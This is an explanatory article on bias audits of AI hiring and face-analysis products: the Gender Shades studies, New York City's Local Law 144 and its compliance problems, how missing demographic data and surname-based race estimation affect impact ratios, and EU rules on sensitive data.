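# Bias audits of commercial AI products and whether they are adequate for regulatory accountability

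## What a bias audit is and what accountability asks of it

A bias audit is a test, reported in writing, of whether an artificial intelligence (AI) product's outputs or errors differ between groups of people. The product may be software that ranks job applicants, a model that scores borrowers or a program that matches faces. Auditors usually compare protected groups, which discrimination law defines by traits such as race or sex. Some laws now require these audits. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, for example, requires them for certain hiring and promotion software. Researchers, companies and officials disagree about whether the audits let regulators hold anyone to account.

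Bias audits use a method older than the software they test. In a classic audit study, two testers who differ only in a trait such as ethnicity approach the same landlord, and researchers repeat the exercise many times to see whether landlords treat the two differently. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) traces the extension of this method to algorithms to a 2014 proposal by Christian Sandvig and colleagues, who suggested reading a system's code directly or sending real or simulated users through it and recording the results. Two years later, journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program US courts used to predict reoffending, and reported racial bias against defendants of color.

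### Who audits, and on whose terms

An automated decision often involves both a vendor, which builds and sells the product, and a deployer, the employer, lender or agency that uses it on people. This split complicates any audit because the vendor knows the model, while the deployer typically holds the records of who applied and what happened to them.

An internal audit is one a company carries out on itself. In a commissioned audit, the company hires an independent auditor, usually under a contract that sets the scope. An outside audit is done by someone acting without the company's permission, such as a journalist, academic, non-profit or regulator. The literature has no settled names for these types. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call the hired auditor "external" and the unhired one "third-party". Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be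 Auditable?*, call both audit firms and independent researchers "external", which hides who pays for the audit and who sets its scope.

Internal audits let developers find and repair faults before release, but outsiders give them little credit. Verma and colleagues attribute this partly to differences in how companies conduct the audits and partly to how rarely companies publish the results. They expect external audits to correct for the developers' subjectivity and produce objective reports. That expectation is easier to defend for a university researcher than for a firm hired by the company it audits, but university researchers often cannot access the product at all.

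### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Most audits of hiring software are based on two simple ratios, the selection rate and the impact ratio. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool recommends or advances. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

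Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group, whatever the employer intended. The ratio for women in the example is exactly 0.8. If the tool had advanced 39 women, the ratio would have been 0.78, low enough to count as such evidence.

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. Under the guidelines, an employer defending a hiring test that has an adverse impact must show that the test relates to the job and that the business needs it, as the National Law Review explains. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US employment discrimination law, has just approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). TrustList's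 *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the vote, on 8 December 2026, was 2 to 1, and that the rescission includes the four-fifths rule but leaves disparate impact liability in place. Anyone with the data can still compute the impact ratio, and a city or state can still write it into its own law.

Disparate impact liability is legal responsibility for a neutral practice that harms a protected group without sufficient justification. It differs from intentional discrimination, where an employer treats applicants worse because of their race or sex. An impact ratio is evidence of a practice's effect, but it cannot by itself establish a motive.

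### Gender Shades and its re-test

Much of the early hope for bias audits came from an outside audit of face analysis software. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial products that labeled photographed faces as male or female, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese computer vision company Face++. All three companies sold the function to developers over the internet, so the auditors could submit photographs as any customer would and compare the products' answers with the correct labels.

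In two existing collections of test photographs, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin, and only 4.4% and 7.4% were darker-skinned women. A product could fail on these women and still score well. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries they chose for the balance of the sexes in parliament and the range of skin types. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new collection.

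The products' error rates in April and May 2017, in percent of faces misclassified, were these:

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faces | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

A vendor would naturally advertise the figure in the top row, which shows almost none of the variation in the rows below it. Splitting the faces by sex alone or by skin tone alone would also have missed much of that variation. Face++ made fewer errors on darker-skinned men than on any other group, but more than a third of its answers on darker-skinned women were wrong.

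Photo quality was an obvious alternative explanation, since the European portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform than the African ones. To check this, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at the South African portraits alone, which had high resolution, consistent poses and a wide range of skin types. Error rates for darker-skinned women in that group were 23.8%, 36.0% and 33.1%, close to those in the full set. They did not determine whether skin color itself caused the errors or was correlated with facial shapes and styles of self-presentation that were scarce in the vendors' training data.

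The companies received the paper, with their names removed, in December 2017, and the named results became public in February 2018. Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini ran the test again on 21 August 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports that all three vendors had released new versions, and that the largest gains were for darker-skinned women, whose error rates fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Overall accuracy also rose, so the vendors had not narrowed the gaps by serving the other groups worse.

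The re-test added two vendors that the original audit had not named, Amazon and Kairos. Amazon misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos 22.5%, while neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men. Raji and Buolamwini take the contrast with the companies named in the original audit as a sign that naming companies works. The timing supports them, since IBM shipped its update within 66 days, and both IBM and Microsoft referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence, because nobody had measured either product in 2017 and we can't tell how much they had improved by the re-test.

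The gains were also narrow. The vendors did not have the test photographs, but they could have built a similar set from the paper's description, and they may have tuned their products to the one task in the test, labeling faces as male or female. Checking whether two photographs show the same person is a different task. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms in 2019, it found that false matches in these one-to-one comparisons were 10 to 100 times more frequent for Asian and African-American faces than for Caucasian ones, depending on the algorithm.

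Publicity brought all this about even though no statute required the vendors to submit to the test, answer the auditors or fix anything. A vendor could have chosen to wait out the bad press. Stronger steps came in June 2020, when IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until Congress had legislated. Those decisions followed nationwide protests for racial equity, and it is unclear how much the audits contributed to them.

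### Accountability as a relation

A company is accountable when it must answer to someone who can judge its conduct and impose a consequence. Kun describes three powers of the "forum", the body to which the company answers. It can demand information, discuss it with the company and apply a sanction. Kun's example is the Magna Carta of 1215, under which the barons of England elected twenty-five of their number to watch over the king. Any four of the twenty-five could bring him a complaint and claim redress, and if he gave none, the twenty-five could enforce the charter by arms.

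On this account the forum need not be a state. Kun counts stakeholder groups that audit a developer and publish the results, and in that loose sense Gender Shades held three vendors to account. Regulatory accountability is more demanding because the forum is an agency or a court, the company must answer to it, and the sanction has legal force. Cen and Alur argue that AI rules are impossible to enforce unless someone can test for compliance, and they are right that a regulator can do little without evidence. An audit can supply that evidence, but the evidence leads to a sanction only if the law connects the two.

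Five questions follow from the accountability relation, and an audit mandate that fails on any one of them has a serious problem, even if it does well on the other four.

- *Does the law cover the product?* Buolamwini and Gebru could pick any product on open sale. A regulator can demand answers only about products that fall within a legal definition, and has to know that they are in use.
- *Would the test find a disparity that exists?* A buyer who knew only that Microsoft's classifier was right 93.7% of the time could not have guessed that it failed on one darker-skinned woman in five.
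- *Can the company shape the result?* The company knows far more about its product than the forum does, and Kun treats this imbalance as a central difficulty. IBM's own replication of Gender Shades is a mild example. The company reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its new version, against 17.0% in the independent re-test. It had counted only the answers in which the software was more than 99% confident. The choice was open to anyone who read the method, but it made the product look about five times better.
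- *Can outsiders read it?* Discussion and judgment require a report that a regulator, a rejected applicant or a skeptical researcher can find and interpret. Victor Ojewale and colleagues, whose review of 435 audit tools Kun summarizes, make results that a broad audience can understand a precondition for any sanction.
- *Does a bad result trigger a duty or a penalty?* Here Kun is blunt: "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." The sanction need not be a fine. Its purpose is better conduct in future, so a binding duty to repair the product or withdraw it would serve.

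Gender Shades does well on the middle three questions. It used its own test, the vendors had no part in the scoring, and a newspaper reader could follow the findings. On the last question, the only consequence for vendors was embarrassment. A legal mandate ought to be strong where Gender Shades was weak, by guaranteeing coverage and a penalty, but it risks losing the independence and sharpness of the test in the process.

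### Where opinion divides

One camp argues that bias audits, as the law now mandates them, are inadequate because companies have too much say in whether and how testing happens, and a poor result has too few consequences. They generally want stronger audits, with wider coverage, better access and real penalties.

Others regard the same mandates as a useful first step, because most deployers previously had no obligation to measure anything, and even a crude published figure gives regulators and researchers something to improve on. Cen and Alur are sympathetic to this kind of auditing but argue that an auditor should at least have black-box access, which is permission to submit inputs and see outputs without seeing inside the model.

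Critics also object that ratio tests are the wrong standard, for two different reasons. Some point out that an impact ratio doesn't measure whether the tool picks people who can do the job, so a tool that advanced applicants by lottery would tend to pass. Others object to treating unequal outcomes as a legal problem at all, and their view now has support in the US government. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) describes the Trump administration as attacking the disparate impact protection in civil rights law. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the protection because she holds that a screening device should measure what the job requires. A supporter of disparate impact law can therefore agree with the first group of critics that a ratio alone establishes very little.

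## Deciding which products and decisions must be audited

Researchers trace much of the trouble with New York City's audit mandate to the way it defines the products and decisions it covers.

### What Local Law 144 requires

Under the New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021), an employer or employment agency may use an automated employment decision tool in hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the latest results on its website before using the tool. At least ten business days before use, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

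The department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires auditors to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who score above the median for all applicants. Candidates may ask for an alternative selection process, but under the rules the employer need not provide one.

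The law applies only to tools that use machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a "simplified output", such as a score, ranking or recommendation. The rules further limit it to tools for which a computer at least partly chooses the inputs and their weights. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) points out that a formula whose weights a person set by hand is therefore not covered, even if that person meant to discriminate.

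According to the department's guidance for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), screening at any stage counts, even when a human makes the final choice. But the law protects only people who have applied for a specific job, so an employer can use unaudited software to search a bank of résumés and decide whom to invite to apply.

### The "substantially assist" test

The hardest part of the definition is whether the employer uses the tool to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The council did not define the phrase. The department's rules give it three meanings, any one of which brings the tool under the law:

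- The employer relies solely on the tool's output.
- The employer uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other.
- The employer uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment.

This is much narrower than everyday usage. Most people would say that a ranking worth 40% of a hiring decision substantially assists it, but under the second meaning it does not if another factor, such as an interview, counts for 45%.

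Suppose two employers license the same résumé ranker and each receives 500 applications. The first interviews the 20 highest-ranked applicants, and nobody reads the other 480 résumés. Because this employer relies solely on the ranking, it needs an audit. The second employer scores applicants with a weighted average, giving 30% to the ranker's mark and 35% each to the marks of a recruiter and a hiring manager. It concludes that the law does not apply because the ranker has less weight than either person. Any bias in the ranker affects both employers' decisions, but only the first employer has an audit done and notifies its applicants.

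The second employer's weights may also understate the ranker's influence. Suppose one applicant gets 9 from the ranker and 7 from each human rater, for a weighted average of 7.6, while another gets 3 from the ranker and 8 from each human rater, for an average of 6.5. The first applicant wins even though both raters preferred the second, because the ranker's scores differ by six points and each rater's by only one. An applicant's lawyer could argue that the ranker overruled the humans, which would satisfy the third meaning. The employer could reply that it only took an average, and the rules do not settle which of them is right.

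It is also doubtful that anyone would mark all 500 résumés. For *NYC AI Audit Law*, Fleischer-Black interviewed lawyers and auditors in September 2023. K.C. Halm, a lawyer, said that if a tool leaves only 30 résumés for people to review, the employer has arguably relied solely on its output to exclude the rest. Jey Kumarasamy, another lawyer, said that recruiters often will not manually review all the lowest-ranked applications. If both are right, many employers who point to human involvement still need an audit. But each employer decides privately whether it needs one, and job seekers have no formal way to challenge that decision.

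### The search for published audits

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tried to find out how many employers were following the law. They trained 155 Cornell University students to search as job seekers would, and the students checked 391 employers between 24 October and 9 November 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then verified the students' findings, and Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

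| Employers | Number checked | Audit reports | Notices to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With New York City jobs on offer | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without such jobs at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both an audit and a notice. Even these documents were hard to find and recognize. Students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, and only 31% of the documents they identified as audit reports were actually audit reports.

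It would be easy to read these figures as a compliance rate of about 5%, but Wright and colleagues reject that reading. They list seven possible reasons for a missing document:

1. The employer uses no such tool.
2. It uses one but does not know about the law.
3. It has decided that its tool falls outside the law.
4. It is still looking for an auditor or waiting for one.
5. It has an audit and is withholding it.
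6. It sends its notices by email or post.
7. It has posted the documents somewhere obscure.

Some of the missing audits are violations and others are lawful, but an outsider cannot tell which are which. Of the 391 employers, 18 published audits. That might be full compliance if the law covered only those 18, but it would be 9% if the law covered 200. Wright and colleagues call this situation null compliance, a term that describes what the public can know and does not imply that a particular employer broke or followed the law.

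The few replies from employers suggest that the third reason is common. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but not for New York City jobs. One employer showed the opposite confusion by publishing an audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool was not covered.

The sample leans toward professional jobs because the researchers drew it at random from a list made up largely of employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates. The list also included employers from an earlier pilot search for published audits, which probably raised the count. Because the students did not submit applications, they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. These problems affect the percentages, but even a perfect sample would not show how many employers the law covers. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación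 and colleagues, 2025) later analyzed the documents that the law had produced, but these cannot show how many are missing either.

### Why a lawyer might advise against publishing

If an audit finds an impact ratio of 0.7 for Black applicants, Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the figure but not to fix the tool or stop using it. Publication gives a rejected applicant's lawyer evidence of adverse impact from an expert the employer paid. The EEOC would normally have to pursue a complaint to get the same information. This legal risk remains even without the four-fifths rule, because employers can still be liable for disparate impact.

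The penalty for not publishing audit results is comparatively modest. The city can fine an employer up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts separately. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, assuming one violation a day, and note that a discrimination suit can cost far more. No federal safe harbor protects employers who disclose results under a local law, and a ratio above 0.8 is not a complete defense, so even a good result brings limited legal benefit. A cautious lawyer may therefore conclude that publishing the results is riskier than withholding them.

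An employer that withholds a required audit is breaking the law, but the definition is vague enough that an employer can instead decide its tool falls outside it. Paul White, an auditor, told Fleischer-Black that several of his clients had put aside their audits after the final rules came out because they thought humans were sufficiently involved. Other companies discussed taking New York City jobs out of automated screening, which is lawful. Some apparently reasoned that they had to show the results only to candidates. That argument is weak, since the law requires the summary to be "publicly available" on the employer's website.

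The audits that employers did publish show suspiciously little bias. Wright and colleagues counted 386 impact ratios in them, and only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, score below 0.8. Several also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues think selective publication is likely but say they cannot prove it from their data. The auditors were speaking from memory about their own clients, and errors in the published calculations could also have made the tools look better than they were.

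The balance of risks may be changing. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) told companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department and advised them to inventory their automated employment decision tools.

### Where the audited system ends

Even when everyone agrees that the law applies, it is not obvious what the auditor should test. The vendor supplies a model, the employer chooses settings such as the minimum score, and recruiters decide what to do with the candidates who pass. Cen and Alur observe that Local Law 144 does not make clear whether the audit covers the tool alone, the whole decision process or part of it.

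The choice can change the result completely. Here is an invented example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job:

| What the auditor counts | Men | Women | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above the median (the vendor's model) | 53 | 47 | 0.89 |
| Scores above the employer's cut-off | 20 | 12 | 0.60 |
| Invitations to interview, after recruiters' review | 10 | 9 | 0.90 |

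The model looks acceptable at the median score, but this employer sets a high cut-off, and men are more common among the highest scorers. Recruiters then favor the women who remain, so the overall process looks fair. An auditor who tested only the first or last step would miss the sharp disparity in between, and 88 women would have been screened out before a recruiter saw them.

The department's rules are inconsistent about which decisions an audit covers. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor counts people who score above the median, so the employer's cut-off has no effect on the required ratio. For a tool that selects people, the rules give the example of 100 Hispanic women who apply, 40 of whom are "selected for an interview after use" of the tool. That count could reflect the recruiters' decisions as well as the tool's.

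Employers can also rely on pooled data from many employers if they contribute their own records or have never used the tool before. NBC Universal's audit, for example, covered 4.1 million applications to multiple employers that used the same product. Pooled results describe the product's average behavior across its customers, so an applicant to NBC Universal can learn little from them about how the product behaves with that company's jobs and settings.

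The law makes the employer responsible for the audit, although the vendor built the model. Groves and colleagues attribute this mainly to the limits of the city's jurisdiction, since most vendors are probably based elsewhere, and partly to employment law's focus on the employer's decisions. The arrangement makes sense for cut-offs and recruiters, which the employer controls, but works badly for a fault in the model, because the employer has to persuade the vendor to fix it. Groves and colleagues therefore suggest that future laws also place audit duties on vendors or hiring platforms.

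### Groups and decisions outside the law

The required tests cover only sex, race and ethnicity, using the categories that employers already use in their reports to the EEOC. They omit age, disability and religion, which employment discrimination law also protects. This is a serious gap. The EEOC's first settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, in 2023, concerned software that automatically rejected older applicants. An audit limited to the required categories would not have measured that bias. The law allows auditors to test for age or disability bias as well, but employers have little reason to pay for it.

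Even within the required categories, the rules let an auditor leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because ratios from a handful of people are unreliable. In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, employers omitted 20% of the ratios for this reason, most of them for Indigenous groups.

The law also covers only hiring and promotion. During the rule-making, one local coalition opposed it partly because it did not cover software that assigns work or disciplines employees. The council later passed *Local Law 25* (2026), which requires the city to study how algorithmic tools affect employees.

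### Lobbying over the definition

Groves and colleagues analyzed 46 public comments that the department received in January 2023 and interviewed 17 experts and practitioners. Vendors and hiring platforms complained that the law was too broad and burdensome. Civil society groups feared it was too narrow, and often asked the department to remove the "substantially assist" condition, arguing that employers would use it to exempt themselves. The condition stayed, as industry wanted. Interviewees who knew how the law was drafted said that vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition.

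The dates do not fully fit the conclusion that this lobbying narrowed the law. The researchers describe the "substantially assist" language as a last-minute addition, but it is in the law the council passed in November 2021. The three-part test was already in the department's *Proposed Rule Amendments* (2022), published that December, and the final rules left it unchanged, according to a comparison of the texts on JD Supra, a legal commentary site. The January comments therefore cannot have produced the test.

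Earlier lobbying may well have shaped the definition. The department says that comments on its first draft, from September 2022, led it to revise the definition "to ensure greater focus". Those comments came from employers, law firms and developers as well as advocacy groups, and the department does not say whose arguments persuaded it. Some of the researchers had submitted comments on the civil society side. Industry also lost some arguments. One platform wanted internal teams to do the audits, but the department kept the requirement for an independent auditor. The final rules also slightly widened the definition of machine learning.

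### The case for a narrow scope

There are reasonable arguments for covering fewer tools. Every covered tool needs a new audit each year, so a very broad law would require paying for audits of software that barely affects who gets hired. A narrow law can concentrate on employers who let software make the decision. It may also encourage other employers to keep people in charge of hiring decisions, a benefit that Wright and colleagues acknowledge. Employers also need to know in advance whether the law applies to them.

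The last argument counts against the present rules, because an employer has to work out how much weight its recruiters really give a score, and lawyers disagree about the answer. Wright and colleagues would instead cover any system that turns job seekers' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Both employers in the résumé ranker example would then need an audit, and anyone who knew they used the ranker would know the law applied.

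This would be clearer, but it would cost more, and an employer that gave the ranker a minor role would have the same duties as one that let it decide. A possible compromise would keep an exemption for minor uses but make employers claim it publicly, naming the tool and explaining how they use it. The department could then check the explanation, and it would at least have a reason to investigate an employer with neither an audit nor a claimed exemption.

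## Getting the data and access an audit needs

Once an employer accepts that it needs an audit, the auditor must know how the tool treated each applicant and which groups the applicants belong to, and may also want to run the tool. The employer and the vendor hold nearly all of this material.

Gerchick and colleagues give the fullest account of what auditors have worked with under Local Law 144. The team, which included researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union, began searching for published audits when enforcement started in July 2023. By early November 2024 it had collected 44 reports from 31 organizations, containing 116 audits when each tool and job position is counted separately. The team found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500. An industry report had found that more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants, but the law doesn't cover all such software,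 so the gap between the two figures doesn't show how many companies violated it.

The search took hundreds of hours, partly because the team knew of no public collection kept by the city. Some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the earlier results. One report disappeared before the team could check its figures. Reports that stayed online often lacked basic facts. In 86% of the audits, the team could not find the legally required date of the tool's first use, and in 62% it could not find the job that the tool screened for.

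### Historical records or test data

The city's rules give priority to historical data, meaning records of the tool's actual use on candidates. A new product has no such records. Where they exist, they show what happened to real applicants. But if a tool advances women less often than men, an auditor can't determine from the records alone whether it scored women lower than equally experienced men or whether the women who applied had less experience.

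The rules call everything else test data. With it, an auditor can examine a product before it is used on real applicants, and can change one detail of an application, such as a first name, and keep the rest the same. Well-made test data can also expose errors that existing data hides, as Buolamwini and Gebru's portraits of members of parliament did where existing photograph collections had not.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has set no requirements for how auditors build test data, so that best practices can develop. The published summary only has to explain where the data came from and why the auditor did not use historical records. Auditors may use test data when there are too few historical records for a "statistically significant" audit, but the department leaves them to decide what that means. It also refers employers that do not collect demographic data to this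 exception. An employer that never asks applicants about race may therefore be able to avoid an audit of its real decisions.

Of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 75% used historical data, 16% used test data, and the team could not identify the type of data in the other 9%. Some of the test data had little to do with any hiring tool. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a function that picks random numbers from a range. Random scores don't depend on group, so about half of every large group scores above the median and every impact ratio is close to 1, however biased the real tool is. Another set of test data produced equal selection rates for every group. One vendor whose audit used only test data showed all its results as green on a dashboard colored green, yellow and red.

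### One employer's records or pooled data

An employer's own records are the natural evidence of how it treats people, because they reflect its jobs, applicants and cut-off scores. But there are often too few records to give reliable figures for small groups. If six Native American people apply, a single decision changes their selection rate by 17 percentage points. Pooled data, which combine records from many jobs or employers, give steadier figures for these groups. They also give a new customer some evidence about the tool before it uses the tool.

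When an audit pools data from several employers, an employer that already uses the tool must contribute its own records, but the rules of the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection set no minimum share for them. The auditor may also leave out a region or a period if the summary explains why. Gerchick and colleagues found that readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit. The employers may also have been hiring for different jobs, and the combined figures can hide a disparity in one job.

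JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, and the team noticed that these audits appeared to share results from the same analyses. It calls such repeated results "silent duplicates", and all of those it found came from one auditor, DCI Consulting Group. The duplicates may be lawful, since pooling allows several employers to share an analysis, and the team could not establish the cause of every one. But counting published audits will overstate how many separate tests took place.

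Pooling data also complicated the calculation of impact ratios. An impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, so it should never exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio that did. Most of these were DCI audits of HireVue tools, whose method of combining data sometimes compared groups with one that did not have the highest selection rate.

A yearly audit doesn't necessarily include a year of new data either. For 25 reports from 2023, the team found only 13 follow-up reports from 2024. Some used more recent data, but others appeared to cover the same period as the 2023 reports.

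### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

A complete record of the tool's decisions is of limited use to an auditor who does not know which groups the applicants belong to. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) lists the usual reasons for gaps in this data: institutions never asked, people declined to answer, or the records are inconsistent. Sometimes data is missing more often for one group than for another.

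In 83% of the New York audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants. Several had far more applicants with missing data than with known data. The city's rules require auditors to leave these applicants out of the ratios and report how many there are. Leaving them out can change the result.

Suppose a tool selects 250 of 500 white applicants and 88 of 200 Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.44 / 0.50 = 0.88, which is above the four-fifths threshold. Another 300 applicants did not state their race, and the tool selected 100 of them. Suppose 100 of these 300 applicants are Black and 200 are white, and the tool selected 20 of the Black applicants and 80 of the white applicants.

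| Applicants counted | White selected | Black selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race stated | 250 of 500 (50.0%) | 88 of 200 (44.0%) | 0.88 |
| Everyone | 330 of 700 (47.1%) | 108 of 300 (36.0%) | 0.76 |

The published ratio would be 0.88, but the true one would be 0.76. The difference depends on a few people. If the tool had selected 24 of the 100 Black applicants instead of 20, with the same total of 100, the true ratio would have been just above 0.80. If it had selected a third of each group, the true ratio would have been 0.89, and leaving these applicants out would have barely changed the ratio.

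In the example, the tool selected 33% of applicants whose race was unknown but 48% of those whose race was known, which is a warning sign. The city does not require employers to publish that comparison, but Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors calculate it, along with a range showing how far the missing data could move each ratio.

The team calculated such ranges for the published audits. It assumed that all *x* applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question, and asked what would happen if the tool had selected none of them or all of them:

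selected / (applicants + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + *x*) / (applicants + *x*)

In the example, the lowest possible rate for Black applicants is 88 / 500 = 0.176 and the highest is 388 / 500 = 0.776. Dividing by the white rate of 0.5, which the method holds fixed, gives an impact ratio between 0.35 and 1.55.

By this method, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The team acknowledges that the assumption is extreme, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. If they instead have the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the share falls to 28%. Both figures are shares of ratios for which the audit cannot rule out a result below 0.8, not estimates of how many tools have an adverse impact.

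The example audit in the city department's own rules has the same weakness. In it, a tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, so the ratio of their selection rates is 0.84. According to a note, these figures leave out 250 people of unknown race or sex. If those 250 included 22 Black applicants whom the tool rejected, and no other Black or white applicants, the ratio would fall below 0.8.

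The published results were already less reassuring than earlier research had suggested. Almost all the ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were above 0.8, whereas Gerchick and colleagues found at least one below it in 53% of audits. These findings are closer than they look because each audit reports many ratios, and a single low one places it in the 53%. None of the low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor declared a failure.

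Tomar used US census survey data to simulate audits that choose among several methods of reducing bias. Hiding some or all of the race and sex labels while building and adjusting the models changed the chosen method in 37% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with all the labels, but with different random settings and samples, changed it in 54%. However, Tomar restored the hidden labels to measure the disparities. New York's auditors don't have the missing labels at that stage, so the experiment gives them little reassurance about missing data.

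### Inferring race from names and addresses

Auditors in other fields often estimate missing race data. The standard US method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines an applicant's surname with the racial makeup of the area where they live. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) gives the formula. For each race, the auditor multiplies two numbers from the census: the share of people with that surname who belong to the race, and the share of the country's members of that race who live in the area. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives the probability that the applicant belongs to each race.

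For example, in a country with only Black and white residents, 30% of the people with a certain surname might be Black. An applicant with that surname lives in an area home to 2 in every 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 0.5 in every 10,000 of its white residents. Multiplying the surname and area figures gives 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 for Black and 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 for white, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.35), or 63%. The auditor can then label the applicant Black, or add 0.63 to the count of Black applicants and 0.37 to the count of white applicants.

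Lenders often have no record of their customers' race, so the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, has used BISG to estimate it from surnames and addresses. The bureau published an assessment of its use of the method in 2014. BISG is less common outside the United States because few countries have the necessary tables of surnames by race. *ℓBISG* (2026) proposes a version that can use simple lists of names associated with each group instead.

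Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates race from surname and address, assumes that the two are unrelated among people of the same race. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026), which describes a working system built on BISG, says that this assumption is probably untrue and that errors in the race estimates can carry through to the measured disparity. According to *STRATA* (2025), BISG misclassified 15.1% of people in Florida's voter data and missed 99% of those in the category "Other".

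Misclassification can make a disparity look smaller by mixing the groups. Suppose a lender approves 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants. If a fifth of the people the auditor labels Black are really white, and a tenth of those labeled white are really Black, the auditor will measure approval rates of about 58% for the white label and 44% for the Black label, a gap of 14 percentage points instead of 20.

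Something similar seems to have happened with small-business loans. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) cites a study of applications made through Lendio, an online lending marketplace, between 2017 and 2019. Researchers found a racial gap in approvals of 1.4 percentage points when they used BISG, but 2.3 points when they estimated race from images. If the image-based figure is right, BISG greatly understated the gap, but that figure is also an estimate, so the true gap is uncertain.

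In New York City, "imputed or inferred data cannot be used to conduct a bias audit," according to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The ban keeps BISG's errors out of the published ratios, but it is odd to forbid auditors from estimating the race of real applicants while letting them invent applicants when the records are too thin. The ranges that Gerchick and colleagues recommend would be a better answer to missing data, since they show the uncertainty without requiring a guess about anyone's race.

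### Europe's permission to use sensitive data

European Union (EU) data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which is a legal obstacle for companies that want to ask people about their race. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, these categories include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. The EU's AI Act originally made an exception for providers of high-risk AI systems, who could use such data to detect and correct bias. These providers are broadly the vendors of products for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit.

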